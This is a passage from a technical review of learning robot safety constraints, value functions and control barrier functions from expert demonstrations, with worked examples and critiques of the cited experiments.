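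Scobee and Sastry's remedy is to add one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability, and to stop when the improvement becomes small. They prove that the constraints chosen this way remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. They measure improvement by the reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the predicted trajectories are from the recorded ones. With one recording of the top route, forbidding the centre reduces the divergence by 1.9, and forbidding the bottom middle then reduces it by another 0.7. Both reductions exceed the threshold of 0.1 that they used, so their method would forbid both.

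The divergence does not depend on the number of recordings. A hundred recordings of the top route would be good evidence that the bottom one is forbidden, while a single recording could easily be chance, but both give a divergence of 0.7. This fits Scobee and Sastry's results on a nine-by-nine grid, where a low threshold and fewer than ten demonstrations led to many false constraints. With 100 demonstrations the method did well, although it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move even without the ban.

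Another experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, with a reward learned from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other cells as constraints.

### A neural network instead of a list of cells

Checking states one by one is impractical when positions and speeds are continuous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network that gives each state-action pair a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training raises this number for pairs in the demonstrations and lowers it for pairs in the current agent's trajectories. Where the agent already behaves like the demonstrator, the two changes cancel out. The agent then trains again under the new constraint, and the cycle repeats. An extra term in the training objective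 pulls the numbers toward 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that find it easier to move backwards than forwards, with a ban on going more than three units back. Both the method and a baseline adapted from imitation learning matched the expert. Their results differed when the researchers transferred the learned constraints from a four-legged robot to two new agents, one of which was the same robot with two legs disabled. With the method's constraint, the new agents reached expert-level performance. With the baseline's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint, even though the test ended an episode at the first violation. The baseline's constraint was too broad, but this did not matter when the agent only had to repeat the expert's task.

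### A game between a constraint and a policy

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe this kind of alternation as a game between two optimisers. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a quantity f when an agent follows policy π, and let π_E be the expert's policy. In round i, the policy player solves

maximise J(π, r) over π, subject to J(π, c_i) ≤ J(π_E, c_i).

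It collects as much reward r as it can without incurring more of the current cost c_i than the expert does. The constraint player then chooses the next cost:

maximise [J(π_1, c) − J(π_E, c)] + … + [J(π_i, c) − J(π_E, c)] − R(c) over c.

This cost is high where the learner's policies go and low where the expert goes. The sum includes all earlier policies, so a shortcut from round 1 still counts in round 10. The term R(c) keeps the cost from changing too abruptly between rounds.

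In the grid example, the first policy goes through the centre, so the constraint player puts a cost there. The policy player now has two equally good routes. If it sometimes takes the bottom one, the constraint player can widen the gap between learner and expert by putting a cost on the bottom row too. The problem is worse in practice, because many training algorithms keep some randomness in the policy by design. The learner then occasionally visits every reachable state, so the constraint player can widen the gap by putting a cost on any state the expert avoided.

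Kim and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a policy with at least the expert's reward and almost no more true cost than the expert incurs. They do not aim to recover the true constraint exactly, a goal they call a "red herring" on realistic problems. A constraint that also forbids the bottom row is good enough for this guarantee, but it becomes a problem when the robot gets a new task.

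### Why several tasks reduce over-caution

Now the robot also has to go from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the expert takes the bottom row. If the same safety constraint applies to both tasks, the bottom row must be safe, and only the centre remains forbidden.

In the version for several tasks, each task has its own reward and policy player, but all tasks share one cost. The constraint player sums the differences between learner and expert over all the tasks. It may choose only costs under which the expert is safe in every task, so a demonstration of one task can show that a state is safe even if the expert had no reason to visit it in another. This helps only when the tasks take the expert through different states. A second task along the top row would have left the bottom row as uncertain as before.

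Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze where a simulated four-legged robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for each step inside one. The robot had ten tasks, each with a different goal. A network trained on a single task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, or taking their maximum, did not work either. One network trained on all ten tasks recovered the approximate layout of the maze.

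Kim and colleagues also compared their single-task version with the method of Chou and colleagues. After ten rounds, their estimate of a position constraint was off by less than 0.001, compared with 0.311 for the older method. But they tested their own adaptation of the older method, because its original sampling procedure could not handle trajectories with more than a thousand steps and 30-dimensional states. They replaced that procedure with a search over policies.

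### Replacing the cost with a formula

The costs in these methods depend on one state and action at a time, so they cannot express a rule such as "stay clear of blue until you have reached green", which forbids being near blue only until the robot reaches green. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) keeps the game but replaces the cost with a temporal-logic formula. The constraint player looks for a formula that is satisfied by every demonstration and violated by as many of the learner's earlier trajectories as possible. The policy player then maximises reward without violating that formula.

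#### The search for a formula

The user does not have to supply a template. The search starts from short formulas that apply "next", "always" or "eventually" to a threshold on one number in the state, or "until" or "release" to two such thresholds. "A releases B" means that B must hold up to and including the step at which A first holds, or throughout if A never does. A state with 10 numbers gives 860 such formulas, and one with 22 gives 4,004, so Cho and colleagues use only some of the numbers to build them. They add some larger random formulas, and a genetic algorithm then improves the collection:

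1. A numerical optimiser sets the thresholds in each formula to maximise its fitness.
2. The formulas with the best scores become parents.
3. New formulas arise when two parents swap branches of their trees, or when the algorithm replaces, deletes or inserts part of one tree.
4. The cycle repeats up to four or five times, and ends early if a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects all the learner's trajectories.

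The fitness of a formula φ is

F(φ) = (share of the learner's trajectories that violate φ) × (1 if every demonstration satisfies φ, otherwise 0).

A formula that excludes 80 of 100 learner trajectories has a fitness of 0.8, but its fitness is 0 if even one demonstration violates it, so one faulty recording can eliminate the true rule. The Bayesian method in the previous section was designed to avoid this problem.

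To choose parents, the algorithm subtracts a size penalty from each formula's fitness: ζ × (average fitness of the collection) × (n − 2)², where n is the number of nodes in the formula's tree and ζ is a fixed weight. The penalty for a formula with 12 nodes is 25 times the penalty for one with 4. Without it, the search could keep adding conditions to exclude a few more of the learner's trajectories.

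#### Training a policy under the formula

A formula judges a whole trajectory, so it does not tell the policy player which step to change. Cho and colleagues first turn the verdict into a cost between 0 and 1. A trajectory that satisfies the formula costs 0. One with negative robustness ρ costs

α + (1 − α) × min(−ρ, Υ)/Υ,

where α is the cost of any violation, however small, and Υ caps the effect of large ones.

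The method then spreads this cost over the steps by giving each state-action pair the average cost of all the stored trajectories that contain it. The state here includes how far the agent has progressed through the formula. If a pair appears in four trajectories with costs of 0, 0, 0.6 and 1, its cost is 0.4. Steps that often occur in violating trajectories get high costs, including harmless ones that tend to come before a violation.

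After each round, the new policy's trajectories that satisfy the current formula are added to the set that the next formula must exclude. The process produces one formula per round, and Cho and colleagues pick the one whose policy comes closest to the expert's actions on the demonstrations.

#### Learned and true rules

Two of the four simulated tasks were navigation tasks, and the other two were wiping a surface with a roller and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. The learner had 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. The table paraphrases one learned formula per task, and its last column gives the share of trajectories that satisfied the learned rule but violated the true one.

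| Task | True rule | Learned rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always over 0.2 from red; over 0.25 from blue until within 0.08 of green | Over 0.267 from blue and always over 0.205 from red, until within 0.081 of green | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Come within 0.06 of red, then 0.05 of green, then 0.04 of blue | Until within 0.061 of red, must still come within 0.049 of green and, before that, have blue (0.041) ahead | 18.5% |
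| Wiping | Force below 0.05 until within 0.1 of the start point; stay there until force is above 1.6 for good | Until force is above 1.661 for good, keep it below 0.062 until between −0.076 and 0.099 from the start point | 0% |
| Peg | At some point tilt exceeds 34.88°; from then on within 0.0072 of the hole, and within 0.0053 of the jaw until tilt is below 4.217° | Same structure, with tilt between 34.68° and 39.44°, jaw distance 0.0055 and final tilt 0.241° | 11.2% |

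The learned thresholds are mostly close to the true ones, and the structures are similar. The weakest result is the second navigation rule. A robot that starts within 0.061 of red already satisfies the learned formula, by the definition of "until", and never has to visit green or blue.

The violation rates average 7.8%. Cho and colleagues calculated them only from trajectories that satisfied the learned formula, to separate errors in the formula from errors in the policy. The 7.8% therefore measures how often the formula allows something it should forbid. An agent trained with ILCL can break the true rule much more often, because it may also fail to follow the formula.

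#### Transfer to new environments

Cho and colleagues then trained policies in new environments, including larger maps, wavy surfaces and holes at steeper angles. This time they counted all the trajectories. They compared ILCL with five baselines, including those of Anwar and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. The baselines' rates were all above 85.9%, except for a reward-inference method on the wiping task, and that method often got stuck at the start.

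ILCL's own violation rate on the peg task was 63.3%. The demonstrations used holes tilted by at most 10°, while the new holes were tilted by 45° or 90°. Cho and colleagues note that most violations were slight and that a single bad step counts as a violation. They also blame the training method, which trades violations off against reward. The 11.2% in the table supports this second explanation, since trajectories that followed the learned peg rule usually followed the true one. But that figure comes from a single example formula, and the robot would still break the rule more often than not.

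The gap between ILCL and the numeric methods is also hard to interpret. A cost on single states and actions cannot represent the order in which a robot visits three regions. The results show that memory matters for such rules, but they do not show that a formula is better than a neural cost with access to the past, because no baseline used such a cost. Two baselines could divide a task into stages, but they had to infer the reward as well as the constraint.

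All the methods also received the measurements that the true rule depends on, such as the distance from the peg to the gripper's jaw. This makes the comparison fairer but removes a difficult part of the problem, because in a new task someone would have to know which measurements matter before the search could begin.

Cho and colleagues used a contact rule learned in simulation to train a real robot arm to insert a peg into holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90°. Each policy took four hours to train. They describe the insertions as successful but give no success or violation rates, so the experiment shows that the rule can transfer to a real robot, but not how reliably.

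### Do these methods need a game at all?

Training a new policy in every round takes a lot of computation. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids this by asking a person to sort demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad. The method looks for penalties that reproduce this ranking, which it can check without training a policy. It can also learn that some violations are worse than others. However, someone has to provide demonstrations of bad behaviour.

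Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that methods for inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour, can often serve the same purpose. Kim and colleagues' game has three nested parts: the cost c, the policy π, and a weight λ that turns the limit on cost into a penalty. The policy player in effect maximises r − λc, where r is the reward, and training raises λ whenever the policy's cost exceeds the limit.

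When the learner also chooses c, the weight may be redundant. A cost of 1 with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a weight of 1. Hugessen and colleagues prove that λ can be dropped if the set of possible costs is a convex cone, which means that adding two costs in the set or multiplying one by a positive number gives another cost in the set. What remains is the two-part problem

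maximise over c the minimum over π of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

This is ordinary reward inference, except that part of the reward is already known.

In Hugessen and colleagues' tests on five simulated robots, the basic version of their method had fewer violations than an established implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method on most summary measures. An improved version also earned more reward, mainly because of a term that keeps the learned cost close to zero on the expert's states. But the two implementations used different algorithms to train their policies, and results varied considerably between runs. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that reward inference is competitive, but they do not claim it is always better. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also examines whether a standard reward-inference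 algorithm can replace methods designed for constraint inference.

The learned cost can still serve as a constraint in a new task, but the agent needs a new λ. A fixed penalty can fail when the reward changes, as in the first section's two-route example.

The same issue limits the reduction when there are several tasks. Kim and colleagues use one shared cost but a separate weight for each task, and a single cost cannot absorb several different weights. They say this is why plain reward inference on the pooled demonstrations is not enough. The proof does not cover ILCL either, because a formula's verdict is either 0 or 1, and multiplying it by 3 does not give another formula's verdict.

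## How is a safety value function or barrier function learned?

A safety value function gives the worst safety margin that an agent will reach from a state if it takes the safest actions. The standard way to learn one requires a margin function and the freedom to try actions, but no demonstrations. Methods that start from safe demonstrations often learn a control barrier function instead, which defines a set of states that the agent never has to leave. Because safe demonstrations contain no failures, these methods need a substitute for examples of failure.

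### From a margin to a value

For the braking car from the first section, the margin l is the distance d to the wall. The value V(s) of a state cannot be higher than l(s), because the present margin counts too. It also cannot be higher than the value of the best state the agent can reach next. V(s) is the smaller of these two numbers:

V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. This is the safety Bellman equation. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the part of control theory that deals with computing unsafe sets.

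For the car at (d = 2, v = 3), braking is always the best action, and we can work backwards from where the car stops.

| State | Margin l | Best next state | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | (−1, 1) | min{0, −1} = −1 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | (0, 2) | min{2, −1} = −1 |

From (3, 3), full braking stops the car at the wall, so V(3, 3) = 0. The two starting states have positive margins, 2 and 3, but only one of them is safe. In general, V(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2, which is negative exactly in the unsafe set.

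### The link to temporal logic

As the second section mentioned, V(s) is also the highest achievable robustness of "always l ≥ 0" from s. The Bellman equation follows from this. Because the robustness of an "always" formula is a minimum over steps, it equals the smaller of l(s) and the robustness from the next step on. The agent's choices cannot change l(s). They affect only the second term, so the maximum can move inside:

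max over actions of min{l(s), later robustness} = min{l(s), max over actions of later robustness}.

The right-hand side is the Bellman equation, so when a temporal-logic learner infers a formula "always l ≥ 0", l can serve as the margin for a value function.

Other formulas lead to other equations. Take the rule from the second section that a robot must stay clear of a blue object until it reaches a green one. With b(s) as the margin for blue and g(s) as the margin for green, the definition of "until" gives

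V(s) = max{g(s), min{b(s), max over a of V(s′)}}.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) covers problems of this kind, in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid failure. For rules that depend on more of the past, such as the drying rule, the state must also include the agent's progress through the rule, as it does in ILCL.

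The derivation assumes that each action has only one possible result. Suppose that braking on a wet road leads to a state with value 3 or one with value −1, with equal probability. The average is 1, which looks safe, although half the attempts end in a crash. Nakamura and colleagues use the average in their general equation, but note that one could instead use the worst of several samples. The robust version in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the worst possible disturbance, which would give −1 here.

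### Why reinforcement learning adds a discount

For a small problem, a computer can list all the states and repeat the update until the values stop changing. But with 100 grid points per variable, a state with three variables requires a million entries, and one with six requires a trillion. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning instead of listing every state. The agent takes an action, observes the next state and moves its estimate of V(s) a little toward the right-hand side of the equation. A neural network can store the estimates.

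The equation can have more than one solution, so it needs a change first. If the car is standing still five units from the wall, its only next state is the same state, so the equation becomes V = min{5, V}. The correct value, 5, is a solution, but so are 4 and −100. A learner that starts with a guess of −100 will never correct it.

Fisac and colleagues' version includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

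V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

For the stationary car, the only solution is now 5. The new update is a contraction, which means each round multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at most γ, so every starting guess leads to the same answer. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of such methods, this property guarantees that standard learning algorithms converge.

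However, the unique answer differs from the value we wanted because the discount gives extra weight to the present margin. This can make a state look safe when a crash is a few steps ahead. In every state in the next table, the car is one unit too close to the wall to stop, so the true value is always −1.

| State | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
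| (2, 3) | +0.75 | −0.61 | −0.96 |
| (5, 4) | +2.88 | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| (9, 5) | +5.94 | +0.86 | −0.80 |

At (2, 3), for example, the discounted value is 2(1 − γ) − γ², so the doomed car appears safe when γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.9 the sign is right at speed 3 but wrong at speed 5, and even with γ = 0.99 it is wrong from speed 9 on. These errors are dangerous because they make doomed states appear safe. The opposite error cannot occur, because the discounted update averages l(s) with a number that is never higher than l(s), which keeps the exact discounted value at or above the true one.

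The usual remedy is to raise γ toward 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes two other discounted equations, both from earlier work, that are contractions and still preserve the distinction between safe and unsafe states.

Experiments in *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the discount is not always the main source of error. The experiments involved learning the values of states for a simulated humanoid robot that followed a fixed policy. The three tasks were balancing on flat ground, balancing on rough ground, and avoiding moving obstacles. A learner whose γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99 classified as safe 49% to 60% of the states that led to failure. A version without the discount did about as badly, misclassifying 47% to 60% of them.

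Both learners looked only one step ahead, so information about a fall had to travel back through the estimates one step at a time. Chen and colleagues instead look ahead a random, usually much larger number of recorded steps and use the worst safety signal along the way. This reduced the error to between 0.2% and 6.5%. On a real robot, many warnings were still missed, with an error of 20% for balancing and 31% for avoiding thrown balls.

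### Risk critics

A risk critic estimates the probability of failure instead of the worst margin. In its simplest form, the risk R(s) is 1 in the failure set, and elsewhere

R(s) = γ × min over a of the expected R(s′).

Without a discount (γ = 1), the car's risk is 1 at (2, 3) and 0 at (3, 3). With γ = 0.9, the risk at (2, 3) is 0.9² = 0.81, because the crash is two steps away. With γ = 0.5, it is 0.25. A discount therefore makes distant failures harder to detect here too. The exact risk stays above zero wherever a crash is unavoidable, but a learned estimate is rarely exactly zero even in safe states, so the user has to pick a threshold. With γ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 would classify (2, 3) as safe.

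A risk critic is more useful than a worst-case value when outcomes are random. If the brakes fail 1% of the time, the worst case is a crash from almost any moving start, whereas a risk critic can distinguish a 1% risk from a 50% risk. However, it doesn't measure severity. Touching the wall and hitting it at full speed both count as 1, while a margin function can assign them different values.

The difference matters most when the training data contain no failures. A safe recording still shows the distance to the wall shrinking, so a learner with a known margin gets information from every step. A risk critic gets the label 0 at every step of every safe demonstration. The best fit to those labels is zero risk everywhere, so on its own the critic can't learn anything about danger from safe demonstrations.

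Many risk critics also estimate the risk under the agent's current policy instead of the safest one. A car at (3, 3) that never brakes will crash, so its risk under that policy is 1 even though V(3, 3) = 0. Chen and colleagues' values are also specific to a fixed policy. Such estimates can predict whether the agent is likely to violate a safety constraint, but a high risk does not mean that the violation is unavoidable.

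### Using the value as a safety filter

Once V is available, a safety filter can use it to check the actions of any other policy. Under Nakamura and colleagues' rule, the filter carries out the task policy's action while V(s) is positive and switches to the safest action when V(s) is negative. The safest action, which for the car is braking, is the one that leads to the next state with the highest value.

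If the filter follows this rule literally, it can intervene too late. At (4, 3) the value is 1, so the filter lets the driver keep the current speed, which takes the car to (1, 3), where the value is −2 and braking no longer helps. A safer rule allows an action only if the value after it is at least 0. Under this rule, the filter would reject keeping the speed at (4, 3) and make the car brake to (2, 2), where the value is still 1.

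Checking the next state requires either the dynamics or a value function that also takes the action as input. The alternative is to switch while V(s) is still above zero by some buffer. Each step at constant speed v lowers the car's value by v, so at speed 3 the buffer has to be 3. In Nakamura and colleagues' driving simulation, each step lasts only 0.05 seconds, so a much smaller buffer would be enough.

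A filter like this interferes as little as possible, but it relies entirely on V. If the learned value is +0.75 at a state where failure is already unavoidable, the filter won't intervene in time. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" under a supervisory control scheme, so that the guarantee does not depend on the network being right.

### What makes a function a barrier function

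A control barrier function h doesn't have to equal the safety value. It has to be negative wherever the agent has failed, and wherever it is non-negative there must be an action that keeps it from falling too fast. In a simple version for discrete steps, some action must satisfy

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s),

with α between 0 and 1. If h(s) is at least 0, then so is h(s′), and the agent can repeat the argument forever.

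For the car, the safety value d − v(v − 1)/2 meets this condition because braking keeps it constant. The function d − v² also meets it because braking never lowers that function, but it is more cautious and excludes (6, 3), from which the car can easily stop. The distance d alone is not a barrier function because every action at (0, 2) makes it negative.

The number α controls how quickly the agent may approach the edge. If h is the safety value, the car at (6, 3) has h = 3. If the car keeps its speed, h falls to 0 in one step. This is allowed with α = 1, which only requires h to stay non-negative. With α = 0.5, h may fall no lower than 1.5 in that step, so the car has to brake earlier and approach the limit gradually.

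In continuous time, a rate of change replaces the difference between two steps. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under action u, some action must satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ∇h is the gradient of h and α is now an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. At the edge, where h = 0, the action must not let h fall at all.

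### Learning a barrier from safe demonstrations

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn h from recorded pairs of states and actions. They draw a ball of radius ε around every demonstrated state and call the region covered by the balls D. They then sample points from a thin layer around D and treat them as unsafe. A computer can generate these points, so nobody has to visit them.

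The learner looks for the function with the smallest norm, which favours smooth functions, that meets three conditions:

- h is at least γ_safe at the demonstrated states, except those too close to the layer.
- h is at most −γ_unsafe at the sampled points in the layer.
- ∇h · (f + gu) + α(h) is at least γ_dyn at each demonstrated state, where u is the action the expert took there.

The exception in the first condition leaves space for h to change sign. If both margins are 0.1 and the slope of h is at most 2, then h can only fall from 0.1 to −0.1 over a distance of at least 0.2/2 = 0.1.

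The third condition separates this method from ordinary classification. Suppose the demonstrations contain (3, 3), from which the car can just stop in time, and the ball around it also contains (2, 3). A classifier trained only on the first two conditions might well accept (2, 3) because it is close to a demonstrated state. But from (2, 3) the car will be in the wall two steps later whatever it does, so no function that is positive there can meet the barrier condition along the way. Robey and colleagues criticise an earlier classification-based method for omitting this condition.

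Their main theorem is that h is a valid barrier function on D if the samples are dense enough and all three conditions hold. The set where h is non-negative lies inside D and contains the balls around the demonstrated states that are far enough from the layer. An agent that starts in this set and chooses actions that satisfy the barrier condition stays in it if those actions vary smoothly enough with the state.

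#### What the assumptions cost

The theorem requires the exact dynamics, both to calculate how fast h changes and to extend the result from the samples to the points between them. It also requires all of D to lie in the geometric safe set, which is Robey and colleagues' term for everything outside the failure set. Choosing ε therefore requires knowing how close the demonstrations came to failure. If an expert drove within 10 centimetres of a cliff edge and ε is 20 centimetres, D includes part of the drop. The method uses the demonstrations to find a region where the agent can stay safe, but it requires some knowledge of the failure set, which it does not learn from the demonstrations.

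The samples also have to be dense. If h is at most −0.1 at a sample and its slope is at most 2, h stays negative at every point less than 0.05 away. Every point in the layer must therefore be less than 0.05 from a sample to guarantee that h is negative throughout. The same calculation applies to the demonstrated states, where h has to be positive.

If we measure distance along the axis on which two points differ most, this takes about 10 samples along each axis of a cube with sides of length 1. That is 1,000 points in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. If the slope limit is 4 instead of 2, ten dimensions require about 10 trillion. A computer can generate points in the layer, but an expert has to provide an action near every point of D. At 20 recorded states per second, recording 10 billion states would take about 16 years of uninterrupted demonstration. Robey and colleagues acknowledge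 the exponential growth but point out that demonstrations usually cover only a small part of the state space.

When h is a neural network, calculating its exact slope limit is computationally intractable in general. The third condition uses the gradient of h, and Robey and colleagues know of no general way to find the gradient's slope limit except checking samples after training. Their training procedure for networks also replaces the three conditions with penalties, so a trained network may violate some of them. The theorem applies only after someone has checked separately that the network satisfies the conditions.

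The third condition is easiest to meet when the expert's recorded actions move the system away from danger. For example, a driver who stays in the middle of the road shows that the middle is safe, but not how to get back from the edge.

#### What the experiments covered

Robey and colleagues report checking all the theorem's conditions in one experiment, which had a two-dimensional state. The agent was safe as long as neither coordinate exceeded 1. The demonstrations ran in and around a ring, and the learned safe set was also a ring, with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.4. The guarantee is correct but covers only a small part of the true safe set, which includes the ring's hole and extends without limit in two directions.

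They propose using no unsafe samples in such a hole if every path from it to the outside must cross the learned safe set, because the filter will stop the agent there before it can do any harm. This relies on knowing that the hole contains no failures. If there were a pillar in the middle of the ring, the agent could hit it without crossing the ring.

The other experiments involved two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 apart, with a six-dimensional state. One set of demonstrations came from an existing controller and the other from people playing a web-based game. Both learned barriers steered the aircraft apart from every starting position tested, and they were more cautious than a barrier derived by hand, which let the aircraft pass closer together. The researchers drew the unsafe samples from all states with a separation of up to 0.55, so they used the true rule plus a small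 buffer to decide what was unsafe instead of inferring it from the demonstrations.

### When the agent cannot measure its state exactly

The method so far assumes that the agent knows its exact state. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, allow for errors in both the measured state and the dynamics. They assume one model that estimates the state from a measurement, such as a camera image, and another that describes the dynamics, each with limits on how wrong it can be.

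The barrier condition must then hold for all states and dynamics within those limits. Lindemann and colleagues ensure this by subtracting a safety allowance from the left-hand side of the condition. If the expression in the condition can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the position estimate can be off by up to 0.1, the allowance is 0.2. Poor measurements therefore shrink the set of permitted actions, and if the allowance is too large, no barrier function may exist at all.

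The guarantee now depends on the error limits. A camera system that is usually accurate to 10 centimetres but occasionally off by a metre needs a limit of a metre. The method also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state, which fails if, for example, a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. A sequence of images can help.

Lindemann and colleagues also relabel demonstrated states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, instead of sampling unsafe states from a layer around it. Such sampling is difficult when the region has a complicated shape. To find the edge, the algorithm counts how many other states have a given state among their k nearest neighbours. States at the edge tend to have low counts.

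The algorithm can train without any failures because it labels some of the expert's safe states as unsafe. In a driving simulation where the agent had to keep to its lane, it labelled 40% of the safe demonstrated states this way. Lindemann and colleagues concede that it may not be possible in practice to satisfy all the conditions of their theorem. Their algorithm adjusts its settings until the conditions hold "satisfactorily", a weaker standard than the theorem requires.

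### Treating the learner's own attempts as unsafe

The Discriminative Barrier Functions of Vishwakarma and colleagues need even less from the expert, because the demonstrations contain states but no actions. The method builds on adversarial imitation learning, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner tries to make this harder. Vishwakarma and colleagues restrict the discriminator to the form

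D(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)).

D is at least 0 exactly when the step from s to s′ meets the barrier condition. Training raises D on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's. Other terms push h above zero on the expert's states, push it below zero on the learner's, and limit the slope. The learner then uses D as its reward.

A weakness of this method is that it labels all the learner's states unsafe, even though some are safe. As the learner improves, it visits the same states as the expert, and these are then labelled both safe and unsafe. The method keeps earlier attempts in its training data, so the discriminator still trains on bad behaviour. But it also treats a safe route as unsafe if the expert never took it. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be too conservative if the demonstrations show only a few of the valid ways to do the task.

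The method was added to three imitation learners: GAIL and AIRL, which train a policy, and MPAIL, which plans ahead with a model of the dynamics. In simulation, the walls of a maze moved during training, and the test added a wall in a new position. Two of the learners were also tested on a small real car, with 20 runs per variant. Each table cell gives the result without the barrier, then with it.

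| Learner | Collisions in simulation | Collisions on the real car | Goals reached on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 20 | 0 → 1 of 20 |
| AIRL | 0% → 0% | – | – |
| MPAIL | 12.3% → 0% | 6 → 0 of 20 | 0 → 13 of 20 |

Combining the barrier with MPAIL gave the most convincing result, because the car had no collisions and reached the goal in 13 of 20 runs. GAIL with the barrier also had no collisions, but it reached the goal only once. AIRL had no collisions in simulation even without the barrier, which Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute to the form of its reward. With only 20 runs, a true collision rate above 10% could still produce no collisions by chance.

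The results also depend on the discriminator's inputs. Besides the car's position, it receives a number indicating whether an obstacle is beneath the car. The experts never drove through obstacles, but the learner did in its early attempts, so the discriminator can learn to associate this number with danger, wherever the obstacle is. This explains how a barrier can transfer to obstacles in new positions, even though the real demonstrations took place in a room without any. But it also means that the designers had already chosen the feature that defines the failure. No such number exists for a spilled bag of sweets unless another method first learns one from images.

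The learner also has to make mistakes to get unsafe examples. For the real car, Vishwakarma and colleagues trained in simulation, where collisions do no damage. Without a good simulator, the unsafe examples would come from real crashes.

### Capping the value of unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, learns a single score Q(s, a) that combines future task reward with an estimate of safety. A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state belongs to the demonstrations. SafeQIL updates the score using the task reward in familiar states, and replaces that reward with a penalty of log φ(s) in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is −0.7 for φ = 0.5 and −4.6 for φ = 0.01. For states in between, it mixes the two updates in proportion to φ(s).

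The penalty may not deter the agent from a shortcut with a very high reward, so SafeQIL also caps the score. For each unfamiliar state, it looks up a similar demonstrated state and estimates how much the expert's action there is worth. If that value is 8 and the agent's score for the shortcut is 12, training adds a penalty of (12 − 8)² = 16, weighted by how unfamiliar the state is. A score below 8 gets no penalty. The cap resembles the previous section's inference that a shortcut better than the expert's route is probably forbidden.

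The cap therefore assumes that no safe but undemonstrated option is better than what the expert did. If the expert was merely slow, the agent learns to undervalue safe improvements. The cap also depends on finding the right demonstrated state for comparison. SafeQIL uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors but ignores their magnitudes. For the braking car, (2, 1) and (20, 10) would count as identical, although the first is safe and a crash is unavoidable from the second. The published formula selects the state with the lowest similarity, but this is presumably an error because the text describes that state as the closest.

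The tests used four simulated tasks, each with 40 demonstrations by people steering with a keyboard. The next table gives the reward and safety cost per episode, averaged over three training runs. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores safety, and VICRL is an inverse constraint learning method that estimates a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | Human reward / cost | SAC reward / cost | VICRL reward / cost | SafeQIL reward / cost |
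|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Circle within limits | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92% compared with SAC. Its average cost was also lower on every task than that of Anwar and colleagues' method, described in the previous section. But SafeQIL still had many violations, while the human demonstrators had none. Its reward was negative on the button and pushing tasks, so part of the cost reduction may come from the agent barely doing the task. VICRL had lower costs than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although its reward was far worse on two of them.

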